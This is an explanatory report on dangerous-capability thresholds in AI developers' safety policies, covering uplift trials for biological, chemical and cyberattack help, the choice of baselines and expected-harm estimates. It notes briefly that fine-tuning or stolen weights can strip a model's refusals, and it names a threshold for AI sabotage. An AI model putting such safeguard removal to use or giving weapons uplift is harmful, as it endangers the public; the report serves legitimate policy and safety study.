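# Lighter duties for less capable AI: dangerous-capability thresholds and the problem of fine-tuning

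## What it means to tie duties to a model's capabilities

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer of an AI model takes on heavier duties. Many AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies since 2023, and some laws now require large developers to have them. Most concern severe harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A duty that applies only if a model has reached the threshold is a capability-gated duty. The reason for gating is that strong safeguards are expensive to build and can get in the way of legitimate users, and a model that cannot do the harm seems not to need them.

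Two small models from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, fall on opposite sides of one such threshold. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) standard. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards were for models that might significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model already on sale under ASL-2, to show that it did not need ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower on three of five biology tests. The other two were less clear, and on one long virology task it scored higher than Sonnet 4 (0.76 against 0.60). Anthropic judged that the results as a whole ruled out the need for ASL-3. It ran only automated tests, with no human trials, and skipped the pre-release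 testing by government partners that earlier models had gone through.

By contrast, in its model report of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) treats the successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, as able to give a person with basic training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released it with automated filters meant to detect and block attempts to get such help. Haiku 5.5 is still the company's small, fast model, and it scores below the larger Claude Opus 5 on most tests. A model can thus be well behind the best of its day and still exceed a danger threshold, because the threshold is an absolute level of ability and models across the field keep improving.

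### The parts of a capability-gated duty

Commitments of this kind are also called "if-then commitments". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Written out in full, such a commitment has five parts: the capability threshold, the test for it, the duties above the threshold, the duties below it, and when to test again.

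The threshold describes something a person could do with the model's help. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, a model meets the threshold if it can interactively advise a malicious actor until that actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This threshold doesn't specify a test score, so the developer also needs a way to find out whether a given model meets it.

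The ideal test would give determined people without relevant expertise basic equipment, public sources and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and have both groups try to make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. Some are laboratory tasks with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one, but sets of questions about biology or chemistry were far more common, at least when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the practice in 2024. Such questions are cheap and much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but passing them does not show that it could.

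The test comes with two precautions. The first is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full capabilities, since a model that looks harmless with poor prompts may do better with good prompts, extra tools or further training. The second is a safety buffer, which means the developer sets the heavier duties to begin at a test result somewhat below the threshold.

Even so, the answer is often unclear. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were out before such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. In practice, a developer's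 failure to rule out a capability can trigger the heavier duties, which explains the wording about "treating" Haiku 5.5 as over the line.

The duties above the threshold usually have two aims. The first is to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, even a determined person must reliably fail to obtain the dangerous advice. The second is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are, for practical purposes, the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so a theft would also undo the protection against misuse by users.

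Such duties can slow development and add expense, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found in 2026. Its policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20%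 to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The threshold was only part of the reason for these measures, since OpenAI also cited a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) of September 3 presented GPT-6 Astra as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

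Developers still do substantial safety work on models below a capability threshold. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 for its handling of harmful requests, for child safety and for its resistance to instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails, and it published the results. Some risks, such as unintended behavior, have little to do with weapons thresholds, and Anthropic tests small models for unintended behavior too because less capable models can still show it. A company can also do more than its thresholds require. Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached the next threshold up, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, yet it gives that model broader safeguards than Haiku 5.5.

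The remaining part is when to test again, because a result describes the model as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), one round finished three days late, and the company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The schedule now depends more on events than on the calendar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. For a model it uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of the finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. All of these triggers depend on something the developer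 does or decides.

### Fine-tuning, open weights and the main dangers

People other than the developer can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further, usually with far less computing than the original training took. Most fine-tuning adapts a model to ordinary uses, such as working with a company's documents or a specialist's vocabulary, but it can also remove a model's refusals or add to what it can do. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who may fine-tune the model and on what data.

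A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filters on the developer's own service don't apply to copies running elsewhere. The main protection left is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so safety depends heavily on whether the test result was right and whether it stays right after someone else has trained the model further.

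Three danger areas recur in company policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The usual worry is about numbers. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would enlarge that group. A further worry is that a model could help people who are already experts to make something new.
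- **Cyberattack.** A model might find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write working attacks with little or no human guidance. Defenders want much the same skill in order to find and repair the flaws first, which makes a blanket refusal costly.
- **Automated AI research.** Here the harm is indirect. If models could do the work of a leading research team, AI might improve so quickly that the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

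Companies set thresholds for different capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and automated research. Meta's policy covers only the first two. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, none for cyberattack, the capability that led OpenAI to pause work on Astra.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is one of several ways to decide when a model needs more care. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it alongside two others. A risk threshold limits expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A compute threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

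| Kind of threshold | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen | Who will use the model, and under what conditions |
| Risk | In aviation, a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour | Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet and that no estimate includes |
| Compute | The line of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Smaller models with dangerous abilities |

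People ultimately care about risk, and a risk threshold would address it directly. Aviation regulators can use one because they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record. They would also have to quantify how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks that discussion should include many people outside the companies.

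Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also covers large models that are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. A compute threshold can also miss the effects of fine-tuning, since a short run adds almost nothing to a model's total operations even when it changes what the model will do.

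Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and companies use them more than any other kind. Developers can test for capabilities, though only roughly, and capabilities are more closely tied to harm than the number of operations used in training. But capability thresholds leave out context. The same model poses less risk when ten vetted scientists use it behind a login than when anyone can download it for free. Meta tries to account for some of this context by starting from outcomes. It describes scenarios that could end in catastrophe, then assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them.

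### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At the time, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. OpenAI followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind had also published a policy by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At that summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a policy on severe risks, and four more joined later.

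California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act then drew on the company policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU code agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under both SB 53 and the EU code, developers must have thresholds but can choose where to set them.

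METR compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. By METR's lists, only six policies (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three elements. Naver, a South Korean company, had a condition for halting deployment but no capability thresholds.

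The count is somewhat out of date because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research but cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

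Companies and legislatures have therefore largely agreed on the form of these duties but left much of their content open. They still have to decide where to set the capability threshold, what duties a developer has for a model below it, and what to do about a model that someone could later push above it.

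## What counts as significant uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools. Any claim about uplift must therefore specify who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what they would have used otherwise, and how large the gain is. Changing any one of these can change whether the same model counts as providing significant uplift.

Company policies usually specify the person and the task but leave the size of the gain vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identifies a core threshold shared by the forum members' policies. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Some members write "meaningful" or "material" instead of "significant". None of these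 words has an agreed definition, so each developer decides for itself how large a gain crosses the threshold.

Under Microsoft's policy as of May 2025, a model's risk level depends on how much it helps, whom it helps, and with what. A model is "Medium" if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. It is "High" if it gives the same expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. It is "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, even if the threat is already known.

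Some thresholds don't involve a comparison. OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds describe what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold instead requires enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out.

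### The choice of baseline

Companies that make a comparison choose different baselines. OpenAI uses a specific year, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to Anterola and colleagues, the baseline for Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold excludes generative AI. Amazon's baseline changes over time.

| Company and threshold | Baseline | What the baseline includes |
|---|---|---|
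| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021, with unlimited access | Search engines and published research, but not ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Early chatbots, which could already explain a good deal of biology |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattack | A world without generative AI | Ordinary software and hacking tools |
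| Amazon, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Other publicly available research or tools | Whatever the public can get at the time of the test |

How much uplift a model provides depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best models of 2023, 19% with whatever is freely available today, and 20% with a new model. The new model quadruples the novice's chances compared with the 2021 tools and doubles them compared with the 2023 models, but raises them by only one percentage point compared with what is freely available today.

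The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for measuring uplift against the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021. If the baseline rises as models improve, each new model may seem to add little uplift even as the absolute danger grows. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, because people are no longer limited to the tools of that year, and the forum regards the right baseline as an open question. A separate dispute, about marginal risk, is whether a developer should get credit when rival models are just as dangerous.

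Most trials compare the model with the internet without AI, whatever the policy's wording. Even Amazon gave its control group a traditional search engine. This baseline is hard to enforce now that search engines show AI-written answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally.

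### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Most of the biological thresholds fall into two groups. The lower ones concern novices and known weapons, where the fear is that familiar kinds of attack will become more frequent. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The upper thresholds concern experts and new weapons, where the fear is an attack worse than any so far. OpenAI's upper threshold also covers a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved.

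For the upper case, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps several hundred top specialists in the world, and if the resulting weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The same test result can suggest that a model meets one threshold but not the other. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that more than a dozen experts had rated Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. A 3 meant that using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant that it was like consulting one of the best in the world. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

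Anthropic had decided to treat a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of the lower capability, which concerns known weapons. For the upper capability, which concerns new weapons, it looked for ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts. Mythos Preview therefore met the first criterion but not the second. This is indirect evidence about novices, because the experts were judging how useful the model would be to an expert. Anthropic reasons that a model can't help a novice reach the threshold unless it can at least give the guidance a typical expert would.

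### Trials with people

Trials with a control group measure uplift directly, but the early ones were small. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study, in which fifteen teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. Fifteen teams are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

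Anthropic has run its own trials for several models. In one, PhD-level experts write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, entirely on paper, with the model's help, while a control group does the same with only the internet. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered in advance what would count as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol out of a possible 18. Experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the controls and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The ratio had been 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

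The Opus 4.5 trial's result of 1.97, just under the line of 2, depends heavily on how well the control group did. Both groups had four days in that trial but only two in the Opus 4 trial. The controls did better with more time, and the published figures imply that they averaged about 0.34 in the longer trial and 0.27 in the shorter one. If Anthropic had divided the Opus 4.5 group's score of 0.668 by the two-day control score, the uplift would have been about 2.4. That comparison would have been unfair, and Anthropic was right to use each trial's own controls, but the time limit alone could have moved the result across the line. Anthropic considers the line very cautious, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It also warns that how well people write a protocol may be a poor guide to how well they could carry it out.

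The figure for Opus 4 also changed with the person and the task. Gupta and colleagues report that in a separate Anthropic trial, where novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the controls. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this trial helped persuade Anthropic to give Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

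None of these participants did any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly gave 77 participants the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

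The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding against 55.3% of the controls (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

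This null result is weak evidence of no effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial thus makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but it can't exclude either a doubling or no effect.

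Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and universities, found a much larger effect when the work was done on a computer. They gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times those of people with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high.

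The exception was a long virology task, where the two groups scored about the same (0.534 with models, 0.582 without). The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper in advance, so no one had to search for it. This probably reduced how much the models could help, and is another case where the baseline affected the result.

In the largest trial so far, run by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with limited training in the relevant science to plan an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to plan how to smuggle nuclear material. One group used a model that Amazon had not yet released, another used a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

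Unusually, Amazon defined "material" uplift in numbers. The difference had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the length of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for writing a plan from scratch and for revising one.

By this rule, the model gave material uplift with radiological weapons but not with biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological case, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test. In at least one domain, the model significantly raised scores for one type of plan (new or revised) and significantly lowered them for the other, so even "planning an attack" is too broad a description of the task. All the scores are expert opinions of plans that nobody carried out.

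Later Anthropic trials suggest that help to experts keeps growing. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virus-protocol trial, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and notes that nobody produced a complete protocol. If the scoring stayed the same, 4.3 is below the warning line of 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to write scenarios for a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Every plan had critical shortcomings, while leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones.

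### Why high test scores and weak laboratory results can both be right

Test scores are more alarming than the results of the laboratory trial. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about virus research, many with images, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement on a list and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. Anthropic reported 47.7% for Opus 4.5. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, so the assisted novices also scored higher than the experts.

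One explanation is that written questions don't test hands-on skill. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it. But the results only partly fit this explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on hands-on skill, yet models seemed to help most with it, and people without models did much better at it than the researchers had expected. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and reagents. They often gave wrong answers on that task, and Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested the correct materials no more often than people without them.

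A second difference is who asks the questions. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image to the model. Using the models more didn't predict success, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of effort. Even on computer-based problems, the model alone often beat the novice using it. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. A high score measures what the model knows, but uplift also depends on how much of that knowledge a person can extract and use.

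Amazon's evaluation involved no laboratory work, but its results show the same gap. Expert judges rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in either field.

Time and the choice of participants also matter. Each person in the laboratory trial had about 156 hours, while the hypothetical attackers in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy had funding and up to a year to work. The volunteers were mostly students earning an hourly wage, and a determined group might persist longer and divide up the work. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, which attackers might lack, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. It's hard to tell whether the trial overstates or understates real uplift.

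The age of the models is perhaps the biggest reason not to rely on the null result today. The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models may not make the same kind of errors about DNA assembly. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a language model write instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. People passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran, and the assembly then succeeded in all three attempts. This is one routine step and requires a robot, but it shows that a model can sometimes help a person who lacks a manual skill without teaching it to them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

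Anthropic remains unsure how much hands-on skill matters. Most experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. This uncertainty is another reason a low test score is more informative than a high one.

### Hard cases for the word "significant"

Statistical significance differs from practical significance, because a large trial can detect a trivial gain and a small one can miss a dangerous gain. The rules for practical significance also conflict. Among regular attenders in the laboratory trial, success at cell culture rose by 17 percentage points, well above Amazon's minimum of a tenth of the scale. But that was only a 1.28-fold increase, far short of the doubling that Anthropic looked for. A rise from 1% to 4% would exceed Anthropic's doubling but fall short of Amazon's minimum, because it would quadruple the chance of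 success while adding only three points.

A small uplift for many people can add more successful attempts at harm than a large uplift for a few. If a model raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each of 10,000 people who attempt some harm, it adds ten successes. If it raises the chance by 20 points for ten people, it adds only two. No trial of a practical size could detect the 0.1-point gain, and it might not count under either Amazon's rule or Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues would count it, because they want to base misuse thresholds on expected harm, which depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. When they tried this for biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. In particular, a trial with volunteers can't show how many people would attempt the harm.

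Under Amazon's rule, a gain at a single stage of a plan can count as material. But an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the value of a gain depends on which step it helps with. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the controls could grow cells, while few people in either group got through DNA assembly and virus production. Help with cell culture therefore did little to increase the number who finished. The same amount of help with the step that stopped most people could have changed the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum adds that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and dangerous materials.

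**Help that saves time but doesn't replace skill.** The forum's account of the novice threshold includes help that meaningfully reduces the time someone needs, as well as the expertise. Applied to experts, this reading soon covers almost any useful help. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" in a literal sense, because they made skilled people more productive. It said that this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. It did so in version 3.4 of its policy, from July, where the test is whether a model can substitute for scarce experts.

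The new wording is clearer, but a model can be a serious help without meeting it. Anthropic concluded that without safeguards Claude Mythos 5, a later model, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the threshold for new weapons. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In September 2026 Anthropic again decided, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of replacing rare experts. A group that already has such experts doesn't need a substitute for them. The danger is that a model could speed up the group's work, and Anthropic had acknowledged with Mythos Preview that it did not know by how much.

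## How dangerous-capability thresholds are set

In principle, a developer can derive a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm it considers intolerable. It traces the ways someone could cause that harm with a model's help and works out the least ability the model would need. It then chooses tests that indicate this ability and sets the score that would meet the threshold. Companies have published their thresholds with little of this reasoning. Anterola and colleagues call the existing thresholds ad hoc, and in July 2026 they tried to redo the derivation with explicit numbers.

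### From a harm to a test score

Developers start from harms of different sizes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, defines the risks it covers in nearly the same way. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A developer that starts from the larger harm will tend to set a higher threshold, because killing 50 people usually takes less skill than causing a pandemic. Anterola and colleagues point out that a biological threshold designed around mass casualties would miss attacks large enough to count under SB 53.

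The developer then lists who might cause the harm, against whom and by what means, and breaks each path to harm into steps. Someone attacking a company's network, for example, has to get in, gain wider permissions, reach the systems that matter, and then steal data from them or disrupt them. For biological harms, the main barrier is information at some steps and materials or hands-on skill at others.

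The minimum ability a model would need to enable an attack depends on which steps currently stop people, so the threshold should describe help with those steps. The thresholds for novices assume that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of expert advice. A developer who thought laboratory skill was the main barrier would base the threshold on a different ability.

Good tests for the chosen ability are scarce. Anterola and colleagues look for tests that bear directly on the harm, that independent groups have checked, and on which leading models are not already close to a perfect score. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because models already scored about 93% on it.

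The last step is to set a threshold score. Ideally, the developer would know the chance of harm at each score and pick the score at which the risk becomes intolerable. These conversions are rough for cyberattack and don't exist for biology, so developers rely on judgment. OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have reached a new level of risk. Because a high score alone doesn't establish that it has, the company adds expert testing and makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

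OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such judgment, that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra clearly outperformed the company's previous model on it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The threshold concerns "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI gave no figure for "many". The evidence is strong, but an outsider couldn't reproduce the decision from the published definition.

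### The current thresholds

The table summarizes the thresholds of three leading companies. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follows the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, and Anthropic's comes from its July 2026 policy.

| Danger | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower threshold | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Enough uplift for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
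| Biological and chemical weapons, upper threshold | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole process without people | None | The model can substitute for scarce experts in developing new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more |
| Cyberattack, lower threshold | High: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
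| Cyberattack, upper threshold | Critical: without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | None | None |
| Automated AI research | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation |

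OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it still applied its 2025 definition to Astra in September. Anthropic's fourth threshold, which is not in the table, covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind also tracks some capability levels below its main thresholds.

### Expected harm and the chance of success

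The usual way to put numbers on the derivation is to estimate expected harm, the average harm per year from a given kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A model can raise any of the three quantities. The harm it adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over every kind of attack it affects.

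Suppose 200 groups a year attempt some attack, each with a 0.0001 chance of success, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. An attack would succeed only about once in 50 years, but the expected damage would still be $200 million a year.

When every step of an attack must work, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The 0.0001 could come from five steps, as in the first row below.

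| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Model doubles steps 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Model makes steps 1 and 3 certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Model doubles steps 2, 4 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |

Doubling the chances at steps 1 and 3 quadruples the overall chance and raises expected harm to $800 million a year. If the model also attracts twice as many attempts, expected harm reaches $1.6 billion. But even perfect help with these two steps would raise the overall chance to only 0.001, because attackers would still fail nine times in ten at each of the other three. A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of knowledge but barely help with the steps that stop most attackers.

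The product can also understate the risk, because some steps have more than one route. If step 2 has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and the attacker can try all of them, the chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. The overall chance is then 0.000271, nearly three times the first estimate. Trying one route repeatedly has a similar effect. A model could therefore add risk by pointing out a route the attacker hadn't considered, even if it made no known route easier. The increase is smaller if the routes tend to fail for the same reason, such as a lack of money. In their biological analysis, Anterola and colleagues treat obtaining materials and delivering a weapon as steps with several routes.

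Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can also give too low a result, because a team skilled enough to manage one difficult laboratory step is more likely than average to manage the next. The product is correct only if the chance used for each step is the chance among people who have already completed the earlier ones.

### A numerical estimate for cyberattack

For cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues started with a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They then estimated what would change if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service.

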